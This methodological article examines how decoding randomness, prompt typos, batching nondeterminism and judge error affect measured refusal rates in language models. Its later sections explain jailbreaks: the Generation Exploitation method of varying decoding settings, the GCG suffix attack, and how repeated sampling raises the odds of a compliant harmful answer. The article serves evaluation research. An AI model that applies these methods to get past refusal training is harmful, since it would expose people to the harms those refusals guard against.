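# Decoding randomness and prompt perturbation as sources of variation in measured refusal

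## Where variation in refusal comes from

A large language model continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers check that training by sending a model a list of harmful requests and measuring its refusal rate, the share of responses that a judge labels as refusals. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for stock refusal phrases, or a second language model. Refusal rates appear in safety evaluations, model comparisons, and research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

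The same request does not always get the same label, so a result based on one answer can depend on which answer was sampled. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from 2024 and 2025, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Every model answered every request 20 times, and a judge labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

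Several things can produce a mixture like this. Models usually choose words partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge. The prompt may also differ slightly between attempts, by a typo or a change in capitalization (Larsen kept it constant, but many studies do not). Even with the randomness turned off, the computation can vary slightly between runs. Finally, the judge may label similar or even identical answers differently.

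### From scores to words

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, describe the usual procedure, in which the model reads the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token, and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

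Behind each probability stands a score, the logit, written z. Software converts scores to probabilities with the formula

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). The number T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand as they are. A smaller T stretches the gaps between scores and concentrates the probability on the leading token; a larger T shrinks the gaps and spreads the probability out. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and software treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is greedy decoding.

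Suppose only two openings are possible, a refusing one with probability 0.9 at T = 1 and a complying one with probability 0.1. Changing the temperature raises the 9 to 1 odds of refusal to the power 1/T, so they become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 3 to 1 at T = 2. The table gives the complying opening's probability in this case and in the reverse case, where compliance is more likely.

| Temperature | Complying opening, if it has 0.1 at T = 1 | Complying opening, if it has 0.9 at T = 1 |
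|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A higher temperature brings the probabilities of the two openings closer together, which means more refusals where compliance was the likelier opening (right-hand column). A real vocabulary also holds tens of thousands of other tokens, which gain some of the probability that the likelier opening loses. Holtzman and colleagues, working with GPT-2, traced incoherent output to this long tail of individually improbable tokens. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at T = 1.0, the highest temperature in the experiment, and suggests that less coherent answers may explain it.

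Holtzman and colleagues proposed a remedy for the tail, now usually called top-p sampling. At each step the software ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. With a threshold of 0.85, the refusing opening (0.9) is the only one kept, and the probability of the complying opening drops from 0.1 to 0. This result also depends on temperature. If the software first applies a temperature of 2, the refusing opening's probability falls to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so both openings stay in the set and the complying one has a probability of 0.25. Readers therefore learn little from one setting reported without the other, and it helps to speak of the whole decoding configuration, meaning temperature, top-p and any other setting that governs how probabilities become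 text.

### The compliance probability of one exact prompt

The opening of a response does not fully determine whether the model refuses. A response can begin with an apology and then supply what the user wanted, or begin with "Sure" and turn into a warning. Suppose the model starts with a refusing opening 90% of the time and a complying one 10% of the time, and that 5% of refusing openings and 80% of complying openings lead to actual compliance. The chance of a compliant response is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, slightly above the 0.1 estimated from the first token alone.

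The general quantity is the compliance probability, written p: the chance that one sampled response to one exact prompt, under one decoding configuration, complies. (The letter has nothing to do with the threshold in top-p.) In symbols,

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,J(y)$$

where x is the prompt, y runs over all possible responses, and J(y) is 1 if the judge labels y as compliance and 0 otherwise. Nobody can add up all possible responses, but sending the same prompt many times and counting gives an estimate.

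A greedy run is not a reliable summary of this probability, because the model can comply under greedy decoding even when p is below one half. For example, a prompt might have one complying opening with probability 0.4 and three differently worded refusing openings with probability 0.2 each. If the opening decides the outcome, the model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, but it always complies under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token. It complies 57% of the time at T = 0.5 and 32% of the time at T = 2. Wang (2025) makes the general point about benchmark scores in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which says that averaging over many answers reduces noise without changing the expected score, while lowering the temperature reduces noise but also changes the expected score.

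### Small changes to the prompt

A surface variant of a request changes its characters, case or formatting but keeps its meaning. A misspelt word may break into quite different tokens, which can shift every score the model computes afterwards. Each variant therefore has its own compliance probability.

The effects of such changes are best documented on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar edits to standard benchmarks. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 74.4% and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, from 74.0% to 64.7%. The same mechanism applies to refusal, but the sizes of these drops do not carry over, because declining a harmful request is a different behaviour from answering an exam question correctly.

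The definition depends on the variants having the same meaning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally requires all variants to measure the same construct, with task, content, answer format and scoring unchanged. Romanou and colleagues checked their riskiest edits with a language-model judge and found 5 failures in 2,400 samples, such as an edit that broke up the phrase "greater than". The condition is harder to meet with refusals. If deleting a letter turns a dangerous noun into a harmless or meaningless one, a model that answers has answered a different request, and the change in its behaviour reflects the change in content rather than in surface form.

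### Differences that remain under greedy decoding, and the judge

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation may be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Users can't control which batch their request joins. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a difference in the last digits can swap them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how such a swap near the start can change the course of a long chain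 of reasoning.

This inference nondeterminism also occurs above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in token probabilities, which could also affect sampled output. Its direct effect on refusals seems small. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) puts the rate of genuine label changes at about 0.16% in three small models when only the batch condition changed.

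Judges add variation of two kinds. A judge can be inconsistent, and Larsen's judge did sometimes give different labels to identical text. It can also be consistently wrong, which moves the measured rate without making it any noisier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate of compliance as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

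where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of compliant responses that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as compliant. If a model truly complies 5% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the measured rate is about 9%, nearly double.

Measured refusal also depends on where the line between the labels falls. Larsen's copyright request received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its compliance rate is 0.35 if partial answers count as refusals and 0.90 if they count as compliance.

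### Dividing up the variance

Variance is a convenient measure of how much each source contributes, because the total splits exactly into parts. Suppose we pick a request at random from some collection, pick one of its surface variants at random, and collect one response. Let Y be 1 if the judge labels the response as compliance and 0 if it labels it as a refusal, and let m be the overall probability that Y is 1. Swapping the two values of Y would not change its variance.

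Because Y is always 0 or 1, Y squared equals Y, and its variance is simply m − m², or m(1 − m). For one exact prompt the same reasoning gives a variance of p(1 − p). Now add and subtract the average of p²:

$$m - m^2 = \left(m - E[p^2]\right) + \left(E[p^2] - m^2\right)$$

The average of p is m, so the first bracket is the average of p(1 − p). It measures how unpredictable the label is when the prompt is fixed. The second bracket is the variance of p from prompt to prompt. That variance splits once more by the same trick. Some of it arises because requests differ in their average compliance probability, which we can write p̄, and the rest arises because variants of a single request differ among themselves. The result is the law of total variance for a binary label:

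$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{requests}}(\bar p) + E_{\text{requests}}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{variants}}(p)\right] + E\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the variance between requests, the second is the perturbation component, and the third is the decoding component. Romanou and colleagues derive the same three terms for correct and incorrect benchmark answers. Wang's version has only two terms, one for differences between questions and one for differences between answers to the same question.

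The decoding component is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and is zero when p is 0 or 1. It also includes any other source of variation between responses to the same prompt, such as inference nondeterminism or a judge's inconsistency, unless an experiment measures those separately.

In a hypothetical test with ten surface variants of one request, differences between requests add no variance. Under greedy decoding, with a repeatable computation and a consistent judge, the model refuses seven variants and complies with three. Each variant's refusal probability p is 0 or 1, so the decoding component is 0. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it from perturbation.

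Now suppose the model samples its responses, and half of the variants draw a refusal with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.8. The average refusal probability is again 0.7 and the total variance is again 0.21. But the variants lie only 0.1 either side of the average, so the perturbation component is 0.1² = 0.01. The decoding component is the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.20. Almost all of the variance now comes from decoding, whereas in the previous case it came from perturbation.

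The choice of requests also affects the measured variation. If the second case includes another request that the model refuses every time in every form, the overall refusal rate rises to 0.85 and the total variance falls to 0.1275, made up of 0.0225 between requests, 0.005 from perturbation and 0.10 from decoding. The perturbation and decoding components have halved, although the model responds to the original request exactly as before. A test set with many requests that every model always refuses will therefore make refusal look steadier.

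### The split depends on temperature

Changing a single model's temperature can produce a contrast as sharp as the one between the two ten-variant cases. Suppose again that the opening token decides the outcome, and that at T = 1 the probability of a refusing opening is 0.6 for seven variants and 0.4 for the other three. The temperature formula then determines these probabilities at every other temperature.

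| Temperature | Average refusal probability | Perturbation component | Decoding component | Perturbation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.196 | 0.017 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.031 | 0.213 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.247 | 1% |

Greedy decoding turns a modest difference between variants, 0.6 against 0.4, into a difference between always and never refusing, even though the model's scores are the same in every row. So a researcher who finds that many typos flip the outcome at temperature 0 has learned about greedy decoding, but rather little about how much typos matter to a user whose assistant runs at temperature 1. The numbers are invented, and real prompts may not be so close to the border between refusal and compliance. If every variant of a request had a refusal probability near 1,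 this effect would not be visible at any ordinary temperature.

A split between perturbation and decoding therefore needs a stated temperature, and both parts must be measured at that temperature. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which concerns models' answers to questions and not refusals as such, measures sampling noise from ten random seeds on a single wording, and prompt sensitivity from 30 wordings at temperature 0. Each number is meaningful by itself, but the two are not shares of one total, because temperature 0 removes sampling noise and may magnify differences between wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* more cautiously decomposes the variance at one fixed temperature and for one fixed model, and recommends also reporting what happens at other settings.

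### Why one response per variant cannot reveal the split

Many studies of prompt sensitivity collect a single response to each variant. If a researcher does this with ten variants and gets seven refusals, the result fits the greedy case, where perturbation explains all the variance. It also fits the case with refusal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, where perturbation explains about a twentieth of the variance. It fits equally well if every variant has a refusal probability of 0.7 and the typos have no effect.

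If the researcher draws variants at random from a large pool and takes one response from each, every label is a refusal with probability 0.7, independently of the others, however much p varies across the pool. The three situations therefore produce data with the same distribution, and no statistical method can tell them apart. Adding variants makes the estimate of the 0.7 more precise but gives no information about how much of the variation comes from decoding and how much from the prompt.

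A second response to the same variant breaks the tie. Two responses to one exact prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which on average is twice the decoding component. In the greedy case they never disagree. With refusal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 they disagree 40% of the time, and with a uniform 0.7 they disagree 42% of the time. (The last two figures are so close that telling them apart in practice takes a lot of responses.)

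Single responses are enough only if we know in advance that repeated runs would give the same label. Romanou and colleagues made a similar assumption. They ran each variant once, treated run-to-run variation as negligible under nearly deterministic decoding, and called their prompt component an upper bound in case it was not. They estimate that prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models they tested, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. How close such a bound is to the true value depends on the decoding. In the sampled example above, a single-response analysis would give a perturbation component of 0.21, which is a valid upper bound but 21 times the true value.

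Sampling noise is not reliably small on other tasks either. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10% and 34% of the variance in creative output to repeated sampling from the same model, and warns that single-sample evaluations risk mistaking this noise for an effect of the prompt. Refusal is a narrower behaviour than creative writing, and the share of its variance due to sampling could be higher or lower.

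### A shift in the average and a change in the spread

The perturbation component measures how much refusal probability varies among the edited copies of a request, so it can be zero even when editing has a large effect. If a model refuses the original request with probability 0.9 and every edited copy with probability 0.7, the component is zero, although editing lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. Conversely, if half of the edited copies have a refusal probability of 0.8 and the other half 1.0, the copies differ but their average is still 0.9. An experiment that leaves out the original request can detect variation among the copies but can miss a change in the average refusal rate caused by editing.

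Decoding settings can also change how likely a model is to comply with individual requests without changing the average. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to 2023 Llama 2 chat models under many decoding configurations. The one-shot success rate, the share of requests that get a compliant answer from a single response, stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. As the temperature rose, compliance became less likely for many requests, while more of the requests with practically no chance of compliance gained a small one.

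Whether compliance varies between requests or between attempts at the same request matters when someone asks more than once. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, its single-attempt compliance rate is 0.2, and ten attempts at each request still succeed on only 20 of them. If it instead has a 0.2 probability of complying with each of the 100 requests, the single-attempt rate is the same, but the chance of at least one compliant answer in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, for every request.

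## The same requests under different seeds and temperatures

Sending the same prompt many times shows how much refusal varies when the wording stays fixed. After removing duplicates and near-duplicates, Larsen used 491 harmful requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two public collections common in safety research. The requests contained no added jailbreak text. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every request five times at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. This gave 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. Top-p was off throughout. The five runs at each temperature differed only in the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws.

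Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled every response. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labeled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The figures below use Haiku's labels unless otherwise noted.

### The stability index and the flip rate

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's responses that carry its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

where N is the number of responses and n with subscript c is the number that received label c. A request with 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones has an index of 9/20, or 0.45. If all 20 labels agree, the index is 1. Larsen calls a request unstable when its index is below 0.8.

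The flip rate is the share of requests whose labels are not all the same. A request with one different label in 20 counts as a flip, just as a request with an even split does.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
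| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The first four columns use five responses per request. Flip rates rise with temperature in three of the models, while Qwen3 8B's rate barely changes above 0.3. Averaged over the four models, the index at a single temperature falls from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1. Larsen's statistical test gives strong evidence that temperature has an effect, but the effect size is only 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. About three quarters of the requests kept the same label in all 20 responses.

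The last column needs more careful reading because it pools the four temperatures. A model that always refused a request at T = 0 and always complied at T = 1 would count as flipping, even if it behaved consistently at each temperature.

### Partial answers and copyright requests

Many of the flips involve partial answers. The pooled flip rate, averaged over the models, is 24.9% with three labels. It drops to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals.

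These three numbers also imply that 4.3% of requests, or about one in 23, drew both a clear refusal and full compliance from the same model, which is the most worrying kind of inconsistency. Such a request flips under both two-label rules, while a request that mixes partial answers with only one of the other labels flips under just one. Adding 17.8% and 11.4% therefore counts the requests that flip under both rules twice, so the sum exceeds 24.9% by their share. The other flips were between a partial answer and either a clear refusal or full compliance.

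Instability also varied by topic. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with a mean index of 0.568. By comparison, 22% of hacking requests, 20% of misinformation requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Models complied with copyright requests 45.9% of the time, which Larsen suggests reflects model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A test set without copyright requests would probably give lower flip rates.

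The published figures aren't enough to calculate what fraction of all the instability comes from copyright. The copyright, hacking and misinformation rates together imply about 132 unstable requests, but the highest total Larsen gives for any one model is about 125 (14.3% of 876, for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge), so the category rates must have been calculated on some other basis.

Larsen also found that requests with higher compliance rates have a lower index, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and concluded that models' responses are less consistent on borderline requests. That may well be right, but part of the correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If a model complies with a request 30% of the time, no label can have a share above 70%, whereas a request it never complies with can have an index of 1. Models rarely or never complied with most requests in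 the study.

### Flips under greedy decoding

Between 5% and 12% of requests flipped even at T = 0, where the seed has no effect because greedy decoding makes no random draws. Larsen's five seeds at T = 0 were in effect five reruns of the same computation, so the flips must come from inference nondeterminism or from the judge. *The Token Not Taken* points out that fixing a seed does not remove numerical differences that depend on how a server batches its requests.

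Larsen compared the response texts to see how repeatable the computation was. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical responses to 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Both models ran in batches of 32, without the software settings that force repeatable arithmetic.

The likely cause is that batching changes the order of additions, which can have a large effect on rounding. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the changing order to graphics processors, which divide up a long sum differently depending on input size, and describes how the small discrepancies pass from layer to layer and token to token.

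Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation. It sent one harmless factual prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model far larger than any of Larsen's, and got 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the team rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rewritten routines increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

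The text of a response can vary without changing whether the model refuses. Qwen 2.5 7B produced at least two different texts for 82.4% of requests, but its labels flipped for only 9.2%. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that nondeterminism hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If this also holds for the tokens that decide a refusal, labels flip mainly on requests where the model already had a substantial chance of either refusing or complying.

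### How much of this is the judge

Some flips under greedy decoding came from the judge alone. The judge, Haiku, ran at a temperature of 1.0, its provider's default, so its labels were partly random. Among requests with five byte-identical responses, Haiku labeled those responses inconsistently for 1 of 643 requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The judge accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips at T = 0, and possibly many more. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips even if the model's responses never changed. That estimate is rough, since responses that come out identical five times may be easier or harder to label than the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, all but one of about 45 greedy flips involved differing texts, so inference nondeterminism is a more plausible main cause. Larsen couldn't run the check on the other two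 models, so it is unclear why Qwen3 8B had the highest greedy flip rate of the four.

Kadadekar estimates that batching alone genuinely changes about 0.16% of labels, far below any of these rates. The models and requests differ, and five runs give a label more chances to change than a single comparison does, but I expect that judge noise and the borderline category of partial answers also explain some of the gap.

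The flip rate also depends on the judge. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the pooled flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B is 32% instead of 27.3%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labeled. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this drop as an estimate of judge noise, because removing the disputed responses may also remove real variation in the model, and both judges can make the same error.

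Results can differ far more between judges when a study counts the best of many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an at-least-once success rate of 100% with keyword matching and 50% with a language-model judge for the same experiment.

### Why flip rates depend on the number of responses

Consider a request with two possible labels and compliance probability p. The labels of n independent responses all agree only if every response complies or every response refuses, so

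$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

The next table compares this probability with the variance of a single label, p(1 − p), whose average is the decoding component.

| Compliance probability | Variance of one label | Chance of a flip in 5 responses | Chance of a flip in 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 67% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 94% | almost 100% |

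A request with p = 0.05 flips in 23% of five-response sets and 64% of twenty-response sets, with no change in the model's behavior. This difference alone could make the last column of Larsen's table higher than the others. A study with 100 responses per request will find still more flips, but that would not mean its models are less stable.

A flip rate doesn't determine the variance even when the number of responses is fixed, because many requests with a slight chance of compliance can produce the same flip rate as a few that are close to a coin toss. If the model complies with a quarter of requests with probability p = 0.5 and always refuses the rest, about 25% of requests will flip in 20 responses, and the decoding component of the variance is 0.0625. If every request instead has p = 0.0143, the flip rate is again 25%, but the decoding component is only 0.014, less than a quarter as large.

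The chance that two responses to one request receive different labels is a better basis for comparison, since its expected value doesn't depend on how many responses the researcher collects. Larsen doesn't report it, but the published averages come close to determining it. Five labels form ten pairs. A 4–1 split contains 4 disagreeing pairs, a 3–2 split contains 6, and a 2–2–1 split contains 8. In each case the proportion of disagreeing pairs is 0.2 + (1 − SSI), so the average over all requests is

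$$0.2 \times \text{flip rate} + (1 - \text{mean SSI})$$

This slightly understates the chance of disagreement for 3–1–1 splits, which contain 7 disagreeing pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's mean index fell from 0.985 at T = 0 to 0.926 at T = 1, so the chance of disagreement rose from about 2.5% to about 12%. Qwen3 8B's index fell from 0.967 to 0.945, which raised the chance from about 6% to 9%. Temperature still has an effect, but these percentages are much smaller than the flip rates.

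Most of the Llama 3.1 8B flips at T = 1 seem to have come from a minority of requests that were close calls, and fewer from a small risk spread over the whole set. Among the requests that flipped, an average of 1.6 labels out of five differed from the most common one. With two labels, flipped requests at p = 0.05 would average 1.1, and those at p = 0.5 would average 1.7. The comparison isn't exact, because having a third label raises the average a little.

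### How far a single response can be trusted

Larsen also measured how often a single response agrees with the majority label for its request, using Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama 3.1 70B judge. Agreement was 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. The next table gives agreement with the five-response majority at each temperature.

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three responses |
|---|---|---|
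| 0 (greedy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one response per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperature and more at higher temperatures. An evaluation that pools temperatures should use ten responses per request, which gave 97.8% agreement.

Larsen tests the responses against a "ground truth" that is the majority label of those same responses, so drawing all five must give 100% agreement, whatever the model does. The agreement of a single response is the mean stability index, because a response drawn at random from a set has the majority label with probability equal to that label's share.

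Comparing a response with the majority label of its own set overstates reliability, especially in small sets. If a model complies with probability exactly 0.5, it has no majority behaviour, yet the most common label still has an average share of 0.69 in sets of five responses and 0.59 in sets of twenty. An independent check would compare one response with the majority label of a newly sampled set.

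The majority label may also be the wrong target. If a model complies with a dangerous request 30% of the time, its majority label is refusal, so a single refusal counts as a correct reading even though anyone who asks a few times will probably get an answer. The 98.7% at T = 0 shows that greedy runs mostly repeat themselves, but it is weak evidence about the answers users get at a higher temperature.

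Larsen's design isolates variation unrelated to wording, since each request appeared in exactly one form. At a fixed temperature above 0, that variation comes from random sampling, inference nondeterminism and judge noise. Subtracting the greedy flip rate would not isolate the effect of sampling, because flip rates aren't additive and because sampling produces different texts for the judge to label. Without any reworded requests, the design can't measure how much perturbations such as typos affect refusal, if at all.

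### Tests on other models

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeatedly sampled responses to about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N. It collected 100 responses per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. The average failure rate barely changed with temperature in three of the models but fell from about 8% to 3% in GPT-OSS-20B.

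This doesn't contradict Larsen, because an average can stay level while compliance becomes more likely on some requests and less likely on others, and because Broadwater's failures include gibberish as well as harmful answers. Broadwater also found fewer failure-free prompts with 100 responses than with 3, and correctly takes this as evidence that shallow testing hides failures. But the count of failure-free prompts depends on sample size in the same way as the flip rate.

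*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. It ran 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts through seven open-weight models, then took the prompts each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at several temperatures. At T = 1, between 3.2% and 17.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, drew at least one coherent response that a panel of three judge models did not classify as a refusal. Larger models did not consistently have lower rates. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a rate of 14.2%, compared with 10.9% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, but among the Gemma 4 models the largest had the lowest rate. The newer models ran with their reasoning modes off. The only large commercial model in either study is GPT-4o, from 2024.

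Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest flip rate in this experiment, 3.2% across ten responses per prompt, whereas Larsen found that 23.6% of requests flipped across just five at the same temperature. Howard and colleagues made several choices that tend to lower the rate. They left out every prompt that the model answered under greedy decoding, used two labels instead of three, took a majority vote among judges, and sampled with a rule that discards improbable tokens, while Larsen sampled from the whole vocabulary. The prompts also differed, so the two results can't show how much each choice contributed.

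## Changing the decoding settings as a jailbreak

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its decoding settings, and Huang and colleagues claimed in 2023 that changing them is enough to get past refusal training. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it collects responses under 49 configurations that vary temperature, top-p and top-k. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable ones, even if some of those are improbable. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

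Huang and colleagues concluded that certain decoding settings make a model more likely to comply, and that their method is more effective than a well-known optimised attack. Chouldechova and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the second conclusion and partly contradicts the first.

### One response against 392

The optimised attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It adds a string of characters to the end of a request and adjusts that suffix step by step until the model is more likely to comply. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, with the same fine-tuned classifier as judge.

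The two methods got very different numbers of attempts. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the model then wrote one response to the request with the final suffix, under a fixed configuration. The success rate of 0.31 is therefore based on a single response per request.

Generation Exploitation collected eight responses to each request under each of the 49 configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. This is nearly an at-least-once success rate, the share of requests that get at least one compliant answer in N responses, with N = 392. It can be lower because the scoring model may pick a response that the judge rejects when another would have passed, though Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowers the rate only modestly.

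They compare the result to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, which would be an unfair test no matter how many patients took part.

### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a model complies with one exact prompt with probability p. A single response fails to comply with probability 1 − p. If N responses are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

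$$P(\text{at least one compliant response}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Compliance probability | 8 responses | 49 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.92 | almost 1 |

If a model has a 0.01 probability of complying with a request each time it responds, a test with one response per request will almost certainly record a refusal. With 392 responses, the chance of at least one compliant answer is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 0.98.

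In Generation Exploitation, the 392 responses come from different configurations, so the compliance probability p may differ between them. When p is small, this barely changes the chance of at least one success. If p is 0.02 for half of the responses and 0 for the other half, the chance is 0.98, about the same as if p were 0.01 for all of them. Varying the configuration therefore adds almost nothing for the attacker unless it raises the request's average compliance probability.

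The reported rate of 0.89 is therefore a poor guide to how often a single response would succeed. If all requests were equally hard, a compliance probability of 0.006 per response would be enough to produce it. At the other extreme, if the model always complied with 89% of the requests and never with the rest, the one-shot rate would also be 0.89. GCG's 0.31 is about fifty times the first of these one-shot rates and about a third of the second.

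Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced on its way to the final one, and count a request as a success if any of them works. That would equalise the number of responses but not the computation, because GCG has to calculate gradients at every step. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a count of responses doesn't include this kind of computation.

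### The re-run

To test whether the settings themselves matter, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with more responses. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B and the 100 harmful requests in the original study's MaliciousInstruct set. Each model answered every request 49 times under each of the 49 configurations, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the highest temperature in the original study was 1.0.

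With this design, a researcher can compare 49 responses from a single configuration with the 49 that come from using every configuration once. Eight responses per configuration would be too few for this comparison. The 49 responses also give an estimate of p for each request under each configuration, so the researcher can see how the individual probabilities change as well as their average.

The one-shot rate of about 0.2 mentioned earlier is for the 13B model, and it was flat except at the highest temperatures. That model's at-least-once rate over 49 responses rose as temperature, top-k or top-p increased. The same broad pattern appeared on a second set of 160 requests. The 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature than the 13B model's did.

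The average stayed flat while the at-least-once rate rose because the probabilities of complying with individual requests moved in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, so its one-shot and at-least-once rates are both 0.20.

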